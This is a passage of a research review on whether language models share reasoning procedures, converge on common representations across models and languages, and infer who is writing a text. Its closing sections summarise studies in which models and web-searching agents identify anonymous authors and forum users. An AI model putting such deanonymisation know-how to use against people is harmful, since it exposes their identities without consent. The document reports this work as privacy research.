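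Hong and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar separation in activations. They reported that a single direction, meaning one fixed pattern of change across a layer's activations, distinguishes reasoning questions from recall questions, and that shifting the activations along it affects performance on reasoning. This result concerns the balance between reasoning and recall. The reasoning itself could still consist of one procedure or thousands.

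### Wrong answers built on correct ones

Memorising and reasoning may be hard to separate because a model can use one to do the other. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch on 40,000 sums of two four-digit numbers, 5% of which had random wrong answers. In one, the answer to 3012 + 2473 was 7143 instead of 5485. The model can't work out such an answer from a rule, so it has to memorise it.

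By step 4,000, the model correctly answered nearly all of the sums that had only wrong answers in its training data. After step 5,000, it began to give those wrong answers, and by the end of training it had memorised nearly all of them. It still got almost every new sum right. This is the reverse of grokking, in which a network memorises its training data before it learns to generalise.

To see whether the finished model still calculated the correct sum before giving the wrong one, the researchers read off the answer that each layer would give if it were the last. They avoided a trained probe for this task because it could have learned to work out the first digit itself. After layer 2 of 4, the first digit matched the correct sum about 50% of the time and the memorised answer about 10% of the time. By layer 3, it matched the correct sum about 0% of the time and the memorised answer about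 100% of the time. The model worked out something close to the correct answer and then replaced it with the memorised one.

In a second task, the model had to combine two facts. For example, if Adam's mentor is Drew and Drew has a crush on Helen, then Adam's mentor has a crush on Helen. For some questions, the training data gave a wrong name. When the researchers removed information about the linking person (Drew, in this example) from the model's activations, it became worse at giving correct answers and, to a lesser extent, the memorised wrong names. So the model relied partly on the reasoning step even to repeat wrong names, which it could have memorised without identifying the linking person.

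Individual neurons in the addition model showed this adjustment. One neuron responded when the sum was between 2,000 and 4,000 or between 7,000 and 9,000. Early in training, its activation for 3536 + 4028, which is 7564, was 2.07. Once the model had memorised the wrong answer 6108, the neuron's activation for this problem was only 0.18, though its general pattern had hardly changed. When the researchers restored the neurons' early activations, the model lost many of its memorised answers but still solved new addition problems.

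This supports the idea that a model could predict a person's mistakes by adjusting a shared procedure. It also agrees with Mallen and colleagues' experiment, in which a model trained to give Bob's wrong answers still represented the right ones. But Du and colleagues used random errors, which the model had to learn one by one, whereas a writer who forgets to carry makes errors that follow a rule. Their models were also tiny and trained on nothing else, so a large pretrained model might store exceptions differently.

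### Moving structure from one model to another

If a model contains a reusable procedure, the part that holds it might be transferable to another model. Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning*, tried this with small transformers, most of them with only two layers. They first trained the models on meaningless sequences generated by simple rules, such as repeating the input, removing duplicates from it, or matching nested brackets. They then trained the models on tasks such as addition, sorting and finding an item in a long sequence.

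The right kind of early training helped a great deal, often because of what only part of the model had learned. After training on repetition, a model that kept all its weights found an item with 18.8% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 99.0% when the researchers kept only the attention layers and reset the rest to random values. The attention layers seem to have learned something general about looking up earlier tokens, while what the MLP layers had learned interfered. But the MLP layers were more useful than the attention layers for adding numbers with their digits reversed.

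Parts from different models also worked together. The researchers combined attention layers from a model that had learned to remove duplicates with MLP layers from one trained on a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to a fixed rule. After further training, the combined model scored between 80% and 99% on all four tasks they compared, while each source model, transferred whole, did badly on at least one. Shuffling the weights within each layer removed most of the benefit for addition and for finding an item, so that benefit depended on how the weights were arranged and not just on their size.

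In every case, though, the researchers trained the whole model again after the transfer, so they had moved a useful starting point rather than a finished procedure. Results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of about 17 points for the combined model on reversed addition. The study shows that some structure can be separated from the content a model learned it on, but the models were far too small to show whether this also holds for a model trained on human writing.

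### How compact the known circuits are

The circuits for arithmetic are small compared with the models that contain them. In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark kept 4,587 neurons, 1% of the total, and gave the rest their average output. The model could still complete 80% of the prompts. But the circuit is much larger than a table of the answers. Each of those neurons has 4,096 incoming and 4,096 outgoing weights, about 38 million in all, while a complete table of sums of numbers below 100 would take less than 80,000 bits. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the same neurons probably do other work too. Still, it shows that a circuit can be shared across many prompts without being nearly as compact as a written rule.

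The overlap between the arithmetic operations is also limited. Nikankin and colleagues found that about 45% of the important neurons for each of the four operations were important for that operation only. Both their study and Kantamneni and Tegmark's used numbers that fit into a single token. Models that split numbers into separate digits must have some further method for combining the digits, and perhaps a quite different method for adding.

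Outside arithmetic, the clearest case is a short chain of facts. Claude 3.5 Haiku can complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Lindsey and colleagues found features for Texas that link Dallas to Austin, and when they replaced these with features for California, the model answered Sacramento. The second step can therefore work with whichever state the first step supplies. The model also has a shortcut directly from Dallas to Austin.

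The evidence on harder reasoning, such as the logic problems in Merullo and colleagues' tests, is indirect. Models keep the ability when narrow components are removed, but these studies didn't trace the circuit behind it or vary who was writing. Claude uses the same entry in its table of sums for a bare calculation and for a journal citation, but this doesn't show whether it would use that entry when predicting text by a writer who often gets sums wrong.

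## Do different models and languages arrive at the same structure?

Separately trained models tend to represent the same inputs as similar to each other. This holds even when one model has trained only on English and another only on German, or one on text and another on images. Much of what they share therefore probably comes from the world that people write about rather than from particular writers. It is much less clear whether the models reason in the same way, because two models can represent a problem similarly and then process it differently.

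### Shadows of one world

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks with different training data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of objects. A photograph of a dog on a beach and the caption "a dog on a beach" are like two shadows of one scene. A model trained on photographs and a model trained on captions share no data, but both have to learn which scenes occur and which are alike.

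To test this, Huh and colleagues gave pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its arrangement of the captions resembled a vision model's arrangement of the pictures. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks also resembled each other more. Huh and colleagues suggest that few representations are good for many tasks at once, so the more tasks a model learns, the fewer representations will work for it. They also suggest that larger networks are more likely to reach the best representation, if one exists.

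Language models from different companies train on much of the same web text, so similarities between them could come from the same writers. A vision model does not learn any writer's style or beliefs from its photographs, so any structure it shares with a language model more plausibly comes from what the photographs and captions are about. But people choose what to photograph and describe, so their common interests could account for some of the similarity.

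*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) gives a more modest reading of the hypothesis, in which models converge on the statistical structure behind their observations without necessarily recovering reality itself. This reading is enough for this report's question, because structure shared across many people's observations does not belong to any one writer.

### Two ways to measure similarity

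Researchers can't compare two models' activations number by number, because each model has its own coordinates and often a different number of them. They instead give both models the same inputs and compare how each model relates the inputs to one another. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) introduced centred kernel alignment (CKA) for this purpose:

CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ × ‖L‖)

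Here *K* is a table of how similar each pair of inputs is in one model, and *L* is the corresponding table for the other model. Both are adjusted to remove the effect of each model's average activation. ⟨K, L⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two tables, and ‖K‖ is the square root of ⟨K, K⟩. The score is 1 if the tables are proportional to each other and 0 if their entries are uncorrelated.

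Huh and colleagues mainly used a simpler measure, nearest-neighbour overlap. For each input, they found the *k* most similar inputs in each model and calculated the share of these neighbours that the two models had in common. The score is the average share over all inputs.

The two measures can disagree. In this invented example, each model represents a word by a single number:

| Word | Model A | Model B |
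|---|---|---|
| cat | 0 | 10 |
| dog | 1 | 11 |
| car | 10 | 0 |
| bus | 11 | 1 |
| rain | 20 | 20 |
| snow | 21 | 21 |

Every word has the same nearest neighbour in both models, so the overlap for *k* = 1 is 1. But model A puts the vehicles between the animals and the weather, while model B puts the animals in the middle. With one number per word, CKA is the square of the ordinary correlation. The correlation here is about 0.5, so CKA is about 0.25. If model B's numbers were all double model A's, both measures would be 1.

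### What remains after a correction for chance

Unrelated models score above zero on both measures. For nearest-neighbour overlap, the expected score is *k*/(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of inputs, so ten neighbours among 1,001 inputs give 1%. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) points out that the chance level of CKA can be far higher. It rises with the width of the models (how many numbers they use to represent each input) relative to the number of inputs, so wider models can score higher without being more alike. Two sets of random activations, with 1,000 numbers for each of 1,000 inputs, would score about 0.5.

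Depth causes a similar problem. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models give 144 pairs and two 80-layer models give 6,400, so deeper models have more chances of a high score.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the inputs of one model, so that each caption goes with the wrong picture, and repeating the whole comparison many times, including the search for the best pair of layers. This gives a threshold *c* that unrelated models rarely exceed. The corrected score is

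(score − c) / (1 − c)

or zero if the score is below the threshold. A raw score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 becomes 0.17. After this correction, the rise in CKA with model size largely disappeared, while the agreement on nearest neighbours remained. Models did not converge on the distances to those neighbours, however. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, after Plato's student, that networks converge only on local neighbourhoods.

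In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) object that this comparison mixes up two differences. CKA looks at the whole arrangement rather than close neighbours, but it also depends on exact similarities rather than just which inputs belong together. Their own measure covers the whole arrangement but ignores exact distances. For each model, it joins all the inputs with the shortest possible set of links, called a minimum spanning tree, then calculates the share of links that two models have in common. In the example above, each tree has five links. The three that join cat to dog, car to bus and rain to snow appear in both trees, so the score is 0.6.

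On this measure, agreement between vision and language models survived the same correction and generally rose with their capability, as it did for nearest neighbours. Agreement fell at both scales when You and colleagues also required the distances to match, and it rose less with capability as that requirement became stricter. So the models seem to converge on which things are related, both locally and overall, but much less on how far apart they are. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) explain the dispute in *From Plato to Aristotle* by ordering such criteria in a single scheme. They argue that the original hypothesis is a claim about one of the most demanding kinds of agreement, but its evidence comes from nearest-neighbour overlap, one of the least demanding.

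### Do models that represent a problem alike solve it alike?

All these measures compare representations of inputs. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, asked whether the similarity extends to reasoning. They gave 800 problems covering school maths, science, common misconceptions and common sense to 16 language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They recorded each model's activations at the last token of the question, and made most of their comparisons among the 14 smaller models.

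They divided each model's layers at the point where a probe could first tell, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. These are their main results:

| Comparison | Average CKA |
|---|---|
| Layers before the dividing point | 0.875 |
| Layers after the dividing point | 0.274 |
| Problems that at most 4 of 14 models solved | 0.897 |
| Problems that at least 10 of 14 models solved | 0.830 |
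| Trained models | 0.612 |
| Untrained models | 0.864 |

Usama and Chang conclude that models share a way of encoding the input but not a way of reasoning about it. Their most striking evidence is the drop from 0.875 to 0.274, which could have other causes. The last layers prepare the next token, so two models that go on to use the same method may still differ there because one starts its answer with "The" and the other with "Let's". In a maths problem, a model usually does much of its reasoning in the steps it writes after the question, which this measurement leaves out. The dividing point marks where the probe starts to work, and reasoning need not start or finish there. The paper also gives a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers in another comparison, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274.

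The higher similarity on failed problems is surprising if models converge because they represent reality well. Nearest-neighbour overlap was also higher for hard problems (0.645) than for easy ones (0.584), as was CKA when the two largest models were included. Usama and Chang suggest that attention spreads more evenly over a hard question, so every model ends up with a similar average of the text. However, the difference was negligible for common-sense problems and reversed for maths, where CKA was 0.89 on easy problems and 0.76 on hard ones.

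They attribute the exception to arithmetic having few correct methods, so that successful models would tend to use the same one. If so, models do share reasoning in maths. But they offered this explanation after seeing the result, and easy maths problems may be similar in other ways, such as being shorter. The CKA values are also not corrected for chance, and the hard and easy groups contained only about 200 problems each. Random activations with 2,000 numbers for each of 200 problems would score about 0.9. Real activations are less random, so their chance level is probably lower, but it may well differ between the two groups.

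### The untrained models and the shared probe

Usama and Chang infer from the high similarity of untrained models that training makes models less similar. But even an untrained network mixes the words of a question, so any such network may well produce similar activations for two questions that share many words. A high similarity score therefore doesn't show that models have learned the same thing. The width of the models can't fully explain the untrained models' higher similarity, because their nearest-neighbour overlap was also higher, at 0.592 compared with 0.435 for the trained models.

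A different measure gives the opposite result. Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, compared directions in 44 vision and language models. They put the activations on a common scale, rotated one model's to fit another's, and checked whether the step from one concept to another, such as from "cat" to "dog", pointed the same way in both. On a scale where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones, pairs of language models averaged 0.91, pairs of vision models 0.73 and mixed pairs 0.49. In a similar test on individual pictures and captions, untrained networks scored close to zero. So trained models share some structure that untrained ones don't, despite the similarity Usama and Chang found in untrained models.

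Their remaining argument uses a probe trained on one model's activations to predict whether that model would answer correctly, and then applied to another model. The probe was right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome, so the shared signal adds only about three percentage points. Removing the signal from the activations changed just 1.5% of answers, though this test used only the five problems that all 14 models had solved. On 224 problems that at least ten models had solved, 5.5% of answers changed.

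They conclude that models share information about correctness but hardly use it. That may be true, but a signal of correctness isn't a reasoning strategy. The probe may be detecting that a question looks hard, and a model could lose that signal and still solve the question in the same way. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the models use the same method.

To settle whether different models learn the same procedure, researchers would have to find the one each model uses and compare them directly. Kantamneni and Tegmark did some of this for addition and found that three separately trained models represent numbers on circles with the same periods. But small networks trained on modular addition with different settings have learned different mechanisms, so models don't always converge on one method even for a simple task.

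### Shared layers in multilingual models

Comparing languages is another way to vary the writers while keeping the subject the same. Within a single multilingual model, several languages seem to share much of the processing. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) traced circuits in Llama 3.2 1B on prompts such as "English: Flower, Français:", which the model has to complete with the French word. Early layers contained language-specific features, middle layers represented meaning independently of language, and late layers contained features for the output language. The same three phases appeared when the model completed "The best dish is" in different languages.

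Interventions support this division. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes experiments in which researchers made a model answer in another language, whatever the language of the prompt, by changing a small set of features in its final layers. The language of an answer is therefore at least partly separate from its content. This fits Grosse and colleagues' finding that English training text had more influence on translated prompts in larger models.

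However, these tasks mostly involve looking up a word or a common association. The results show that languages share representations of meaning, but not that a model carries out a long argument the same way in each language. Training one model on many languages also encourages sharing, because they all have to fit into the same parameters.

### Models that each know one language

Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, removed that reason by comparing models each trained on a single language. Their main set covered nine languages, giving 36 pairs. The models had the same design but separate parameters, vocabularies and training texts, and English made up at most 0.1% of the non-English models' training text.

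The researchers gave each pair of models translations of the same sentences. CKA in the last layer averaged 0.78, compared with 0.17 when they shuffled one side so that the sentences no longer matched. CKA was higher for related languages, at 0.82 for English and German compared with 0.64 for Chinese and Arabic. It also rose as the training text grew from 5 to 1,000 megabytes. Five larger models from different research groups, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters each, averaged 0.71 for matching sentences and 0.18 for shuffled ones.

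Zhou and colleagues then tried to map one model's activations onto another's with a single rotation, which turns the whole arrangement without stretching it. They fitted the rotation on some of the sentence pairs and tested it on the rest. The rotated activations of a sentence were closest to those of its correct translation 88.7% of the time, compared with 0.2% without the rotation. More flexible mappings did worse, at about 81%.

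The same rotation could also transfer facts between models. For example, the researchers could take the English model's activations for "France" in "The capital of France is", rotate them, and substitute them for the activations of another country's name in a German sentence about that country's capital. Across many pairs of countries, this made the English sentence's capital more likely in the German model 85% of the time. Activations taken from the German model itself did so 98% of the time, and random ones about half the time. Across five target languages, the rotation's success rate ranged from 66% to 85%.

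The success rate counts any increase in the probability of the new capital, even if another answer stays more likely, so a success doesn't always mean that the German model's prediction flipped, as the paper describes it. The activations for "France" may already contain information about Paris, so the German model might only have to read out the answer. Either way, the experiment tests recall of facts rather than reasoning.

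It is still good evidence that shared structure doesn't depend on particular writers. Apart from quotations and translations, different people wrote the English and German texts, yet the two models arranged the same meanings in similar ways. The remaining common factors are the world the texts describe, the topics people everywhere write about, and whatever features the languages share.

### Why translations meet in the middle

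In *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain these results by supposing that text has a hidden hierarchy. The upper levels hold abstract content, which languages share, and the lower levels hold each language's words and local grammar. To make this precise, they invented pairs of languages in which every sentence is built as a tree. The symbol at the top expands into two, each of those expands into two more, and so on for four levels, which gives a sentence of 16 tokens. The two languages in a pair share the rules at the top of the tree but have their own rules and symbols at the bottom.

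Belief propagation is the best possible way to predict the next token in such a language. It starts from the tokens seen so far and works up the tree, calculating the probability of each hidden symbol at each level, then works back down to the next token. The two languages share the steps near the top of the tree but not those near the bottom. If a network carries out one step per layer, its representations of translations should be most similar in the middle layers.

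Small transformers trained on the invented languages behaved this way, as did OLMo 3 7B on English and Polish. The theory also explains why similar languages have more similar representations, since they share more levels of the tree. Similarity grows with training because a network needs enough data to learn the upper levels. Even two networks each trained on a single invented language were most alike in their middle layers.

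Doshi and colleagues distinguish this similarity from what they call alignment. Two languages are similar if their sentences have the same neighbours, and aligned if the model also represents their content along the same directions. When languages are aligned, a probe trained on one works on the other without further training. A single network trained on both invented languages represented them similarly but never aligned them when no training sentence mixed the two. Mixed sentences produced alignment, and the amount of data needed was inversely proportional to the rate of mixing.

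This matters for shared reasoning because a network with two nearly identical copies of a procedure, one per language, could score very high on CKA or nearest-neighbour overlap. Alignment is better evidence of a single copy, although a probe alone can't show that both languages use the same circuit. Real training text contains many passages that mix languages. Doshi and colleagues also cite earlier work in which multilingual models trained on a task in one language could often do it in others, as we would expect if the languages are aligned.

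Each layer of a model passes on a lot of information from the layer before it, including details of the particular language. The theory also predicted that if the middle layers compute shared content, removing everything in a layer that could be predicted from the previous one would make translations look more alike. The researchers confirmed this in Mistral 7B and OLMo 3 7B, using translated proceedings of the European Parliament. So the languages seem to share some of what the layers newly compute, as well as what they pass on. But the theory describes inferring hidden content from text, which is closer to comprehension than to solving a problem step by step.

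### Agreement about effects on the output

A model's representations affect its output only through later layers. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) therefore compared the effects of activations on outputs. For each word, they calculated which small change to a given layer's activations would most increase a model's tendency to produce that word. This change, the word's vector, depends on all later layers.

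Murphy and Brostow compared 23 language models from five families, using 1,456 words and a version of CKA that corrects for chance. Agreement between families rose from 0.50 in the first layer to 0.78 in late layers, and was close to zero when they shuffled the words. Some of this agreement comes from the last set of weights, which converts activations into scores for words and already places related words close together. When they kept those weights but reset the other layers to random values, agreement was 0.57. The learned layers account for the remaining 0.21.

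This rise is the opposite of what Usama and Chang found in later layers, but it fits with the high agreement Zhou and colleagues found in the last layer. The studies used different inputs and measured different things, so they don't strictly contradict each other. But they make it unlikely that late layers always diverge, and the drop on the 800 problems may have more to do with those questions and how models begin their answers.

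As in the work on single-language models, one rotation could translate vectors between the models. Murphy and Brostow fitted it on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others. Pushing a model towards "dog" should also make "puppy" more likely, and "carburetor" much less so. The rotated vectors reproduced these side effects 92% as well as the best linear mapping.

The rotation also worked between text and images. The researchers took the difference between the vectors for "elephant" and "dog" in Llama 3.1 8B, which was trained only on text. They added it to the representation of one half of a picture of two dogs in Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about images. Qwen3-VL then reported an elephant in that half and a dog in the other. In 92% of tests across four language models and 24 pairs of objects, Qwen3-VL named the new object in the altered half only.

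Qwen3-VL had trained on both images and text, which could explain the match, so the researchers repeated the test with 19 image classifiers that had never trained on text. All 437 pairs of a language model and a classifier showed some effect in both directions, but the effect was only 20% to 23% as strong as with the receiving model's own vectors. About two-thirds of the increase in a class's score also went to closely related classes, so much of what transferred was a general category rather than a specific object.

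The activations of vision models trained without any categories agreed with those of language models, but their effects did not. Agreement on effects therefore seems to require training a model to name things. The classifiers had learned 1,000 categories that people had drawn up, so their agreement with language models is weaker evidence than it first appears that the structure comes from the world alone.

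Murphy and Brostow conclude that models converge on both their representations and how they act on them. Their evidence goes further than the earlier comparisons of encoded inputs, because changing the activations changed the answers. But each test pushes a model towards a single word or object and measures the immediate effect. Two models could respond in the same way to a push towards "elephant" and still use different procedures to add two numbers or follow an argument.

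## Do models work out who is writing?

Language models infer some things about a writer from the text and use these to predict what comes next. The evidence is fairly good for broad types of writer, such as people who tend to get facts right, and for some authors who have published a lot. It is much weaker for ordinary individuals. Models have identified many people from anonymous text, but often because the text included facts about them or because the model could search the web.

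### Beliefs and goals behind a text

The structure that models share across languages can't by itself explain how a model predicts two writers who disagree about the same facts. Andreas argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that predicting them requires a guess about the author. People's beliefs and desires shape what they want to communicate, which they then put into words. A model sees only the words, but it can improve its predictions by inferring the author's beliefs from them and using those beliefs to predict the next words.

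Andreas claims that current models sometimes form approximate, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of the author, or of other people in the text, and that these representations affect what the models predict.

Andreas tested both on the toy encyclopedia from the first section, whose authors hold different sets of beliefs. He trained a small network on 10,000 unlabelled articles of ten propositions each. By the fifth token of a new article, a probe could identify the author's type with 98% accuracy. When he set the network's starting state to its average over articles by one type of author, it produced text of that type 89% of the time.

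He also cites an experiment on real text, in which Radford and colleagues (2017) trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews. A single neuron indicated whether a review was positive or negative with 92% accuracy, although the network had never seen the star ratings. Fixing the neuron at a high or low value changed the sentiment of the reviews the network wrote. However, the same person can write both positive and negative reviews, so this neuron tracks what a writer wants to communicate in one text, not who the writer is.

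Andreas says that such experiments reveal only narrow slices of an author's state. He also gives an example of a model failing to keep an author consistent. A version of GPT-3 wrote that the narrator had never eaten grilled cheese before their mother died, and then that their mother had always made it for them when they were a child.

### How fast the evidence adds up

In an invented example, 5% of writers habitually drop carries. They do so in 90% of sums with a carry, while other writers do so in 1%. Suppose a text contains one dropped carry. By Bayes' rule, the probability that its writer has the habit is

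0.05 × 0.9 / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.01) = 0.045 / 0.0545 ≈ 83%

The table shows how this probability changes with the evidence and how it affects the prediction for 46 + 37, where dropping the carry gives 73.

| Evidence in the text | Writer has the habit | Next answer is 73 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% |
| One dropped carry | 83% | 74% |
| Two dropped carries | 99.8% | 90% |
| One dropped carry and one correct carry | 32% | 30% |

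Two mistakes make the habit almost certain, but they don't identify the person. Writers with the same habit would make such mistakes equally often, so a model couldn't distinguish between them using sums alone, however many it had. It would need other evidence, such as their vocabulary or subject matter.

Xie, Liang and colleagues explain in-context learning the same way. Each example in a prompt makes some hidden concepts more likely and others less likely, so the model's answers change while its weights stay fixed. A model that starts dropping carries after two examples may therefore have inferred that the writer is careless, or that the task is to add without carrying.

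An ideal predictor that has to infer the writer from the text does only slightly worse than one given that information at the start. In this example, it gives any text by a carry-dropper at least 5% of the probability it would give if the habit were specified in advance. Its total loss is therefore higher by at most log₂(1/0.05), or about 4.3 bits, however long the text is.

It is less clear how much inferring the writer helps a model predict ordinary prose. The forum post *Truesight* claims that who is writing is the strongest predictor of the next token, but this can hardly be true in the middle of a word or a common phrase. The online note *sae truesight* proposes measuring the effect by forcing a model to treat one person's text as somebody else's and recording how much worse its predictions become. It gives 0.01 bits per character as a hypothetical result.

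### Truthful and untruthful writers

Joshi and colleagues looked for a representation of how truthful a writer is. They used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. Andreas reports that a model's share of truthful answers on this test rose from about 38% to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and fell to less than 20% when the prompt was full of conspiracy theories.

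Joshi and colleagues gave the questions to Alpaca, a model trained to follow instructions. They then trained probes to predict, from its activations before it answered, whether the answer would be truthful. The best probe had an F1 score of about 0.65, better than chance but far from reliable. Its performance improved as the model read more of the question. The researchers suggest that the model infers from the question whether a truthful kind of person would be answering. But they say the probe may be detecting the style of the question or a false assumption in it.

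They next trained Alpaca on truthful answers to some of the questions and tested it on others about unrelated facts. Its share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74% according to an automatic judge, and from 32% to 58% according to human judges. Training on untruthful answers lowered the share to 10% according to the automatic judge, while training on ordinary trivia questions did not raise it. This suggests that the model had some general representation of truthfulness that training could turn up or down.

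However, "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA, so the model might have learned to be more sceptical of its questions. On a different set of misconceptions, training on truthful answers raised its score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error. Training on untruthful answers lowered the score to 31%.

In a more controlled experiment, Joshi and colleagues trained small transformers only on equations. Each equation began with a label for its writer, and each operator had a true and a false meaning. For example, an operator's true meaning might be addition, so that 3 and 2 give 5, while a writer who misunderstood it would subtract and get 1. In one version of the data, some writers were usually right about every operator and others were usually wrong. Models trained on this version applied the true meaning for a truthful writer even when that writer had never used the operator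 in the training data. They failed to do so when no group of writers was consistently truthful.

The researchers also tested whether the network calculated one answer or both. For each of four writers, one probe recovered the true answer 92% to 100% of the time, and another recovered the false answer 79% to 96% of the time. Probes for the answer to an unrelated operation did much worse, at 45% to 48% and 24% to 25%. This suggests that the network calculated both answers and selected one according to the writer. The result resembles those of experiments by Mallen and colleagues and by Du and colleagues, in which correct answers were still present in models that had learned to give wrong ones. But these networks were tiny and were given labels identifying the writer.

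### Roles that a chatbot plays

Recent work on personas in larger models mostly concerns the characters a chatbot adopts in its own replies. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) recorded the average activations of three models, including Llama 3.3 70B, as they played many different roles. These activations varied most along a direction that roughly matched how much a role resembled the default assistant. On a scale from 0 to 1, the assistant was 0.03 from one end of this direction, but at least 0.27 from either end of the next nine directions.

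Interventions show that such directions affect behaviour. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reviews work by Chen and colleagues (2025), who found directions for traits such as flattery and making things up, and could use them to monitor a trait or make it stronger or weaker. *Many Are My Names* (2026) reports that in a small version of Google's Gemma, personas become more distinct from the assistant from layer to layer because the model adds content specific to the persona. This fits the idea that a model adjusts shared machinery for each character.

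However, these models had already learned to play an assistant in post-training, and in the role-playing experiments a prompt assigned the role. Inferring an unknown writer from a text is harder. The models also had to produce the character's words, whereas a test of author modelling would measure what they had inferred about the person who wrote the prompt.

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer, informally compared how the base and chatbot versions of GPT-4 guessed who had written online comments. For one of Gwern's own comments, the base model gave several plausible names, while the chatbot tended to name famous AI researchers whose writing was nothing like the comment. For somebody else's comment, the base model assigned probabilities of 0.96% and 0.27% to two plausible but wrong candidates. Post-training may therefore make a model's guesses less varied without removing its ability to infer who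 is writing, but a few comments cannot show how often this happens.

### Matching one text to another

A model that identifies a writer may have recognised a style, reasoned from facts in the text, searched the web or recalled the writer from its training data. Style is easiest to study when the prompt contains samples of each candidate's writing, because the model then doesn't need to already know the candidates.

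Huang, Chen and Shu (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Identify Authorship?*, gave GPT-4 Turbo a blog post and samples by ten bloggers, one of whom had written the post. The model chose the right blogger 37% of the time with a basic prompt, and 87% when the prompt told it to consider features such as punctuation, rare words and misspellings. For work emails, the figures were 73% and 90%. With twenty candidates, its best scores were lower, at 63% on blogs and 80% on emails. These results are striking because most of the writers were not famous, but each test used only a few dozen texts.

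Each person also tends to write about the same subjects, so a model may be matching topics. *AIDBench* (Wen, Guo and Zhang, 2024) tried to separate topic from style by asking models whether two *Guardian* articles had the same author. Pairs by one author covered different topics, while pairs by different authors shared a topic. In one test, a quarter of the pairs had a single author, so a model guessing at random would be right in 25% of the matches it claimed. GPT-4 Turbo was right in 46% of its claimed matches. Of the other four models, one reached 32% and the rest did no better than chance.

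So at least one model of that period could recognise something like a personal style, but much of the success in easier tests may have come from similarities in topic. In either case, the model was comparing texts in its prompt. This is author modelling in the second sense described in the first section, where a model infers a person's habits from what it has just read.

### Choosing a researcher from an abstract

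In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) gave models the title and abstract of a scientific paper and the names of five researchers, but no samples of the researchers' work. One of the five had written the paper, and the other four worked on related topics. Qwen2.5-72B ranked the true author first in 42% of cases, compared with 11% for twenty graduate researchers. Gloire and Mitra report that the models had no web access and that the papers came out after the models' training data ended.

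The gap between models and people is less informative than it looks. The human researchers did worse than the 20% expected from guessing. They got 11 of 100 judgements right, and guessing would produce a score that low only about 1% of the time. Something about the task may have steered them towards the wrong names. They also judged only machine-learning papers, while the models' papers came from many fields. Comparing the model's 42% with the 20% expected from guessing is safer, and still shows a clear effect.

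The prompt identified the candidates only by name, so any other information about them must have come from the model's weights. That information seems to be mainly about research interests. When the four wrong candidates came from unrelated fields, the same model's accuracy rose to 69%. When they came from a database better at finding researchers with similar interests, Llama 3 70B's accuracy fell from 40% to 37%. Gloire and Mitra describe the remaining signal as a way of framing problems and say they excluded cues from style. But the models received the original abstracts, so style could have helped too.

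Gloire and Mitra also report that an author's fame made little difference. They checked how often the true author was among the candidates that together received half of the model's confidence. This happened 54% of the time for the paper's most published author and 52% for its least published. Chance alone would give about 40%, because the model was selecting about two candidates out of five. The model may therefore have some information about researchers who have published little, or it may be using clues in the names, such as nationality.

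In early trials, Gloire and Mitra let the models name authors without a list, but the answers were too sparse and inconsistent to analyse. A model can therefore be able to pick an author out of five people but unable to name them unprompted.

### Facts in the text and on the web

Many writers reveal more about who they are through the content of their writing than through its style. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested an AI agent that could search the web in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the profiles of 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum. The agent correctly identified 226 of the users (67%), and 90% of the names it gave were correct. It also identified 9 of 33 scientists from interviews about their use of AI, though the researchers couldn't fully verify those matches.

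All 338 users had publicly linked their accounts to their real identities, which let the researchers check the answers. People who do this probably reveal more about themselves than people who want to stay anonymous. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that such profiles are much easier to identify than most.

They also tested models without web search by giving them profiles from two sites to compare. With about 89,000 Hacker News accounts to choose from, their best system found the right account for 55% of LinkedIn profiles at 90% precision. On Reddit, another forum, they split each user's comments about films into two profiles and tried to match them. The success rate rose from 3% for users who mentioned only one film in both profiles to 48% for those who mentioned ten or more. Each shared detail is weak evidence, but the details add up, as dropped carries do.

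These results show that models can reason from disclosed facts. Lermen and colleagues say that their methods rely mainly on content and that a skilled investigator would notice the same clues more slowly. They suspect that the models had trained on text from Hacker News and Reddit, so memory may have helped. More reasoning effort improved the results, which they take as some evidence that memorisation was not the whole explanation. However, longer reasoning could also help a model recall memorised text, so the improvement doesn't cleanly separate reasoning from memorisation.

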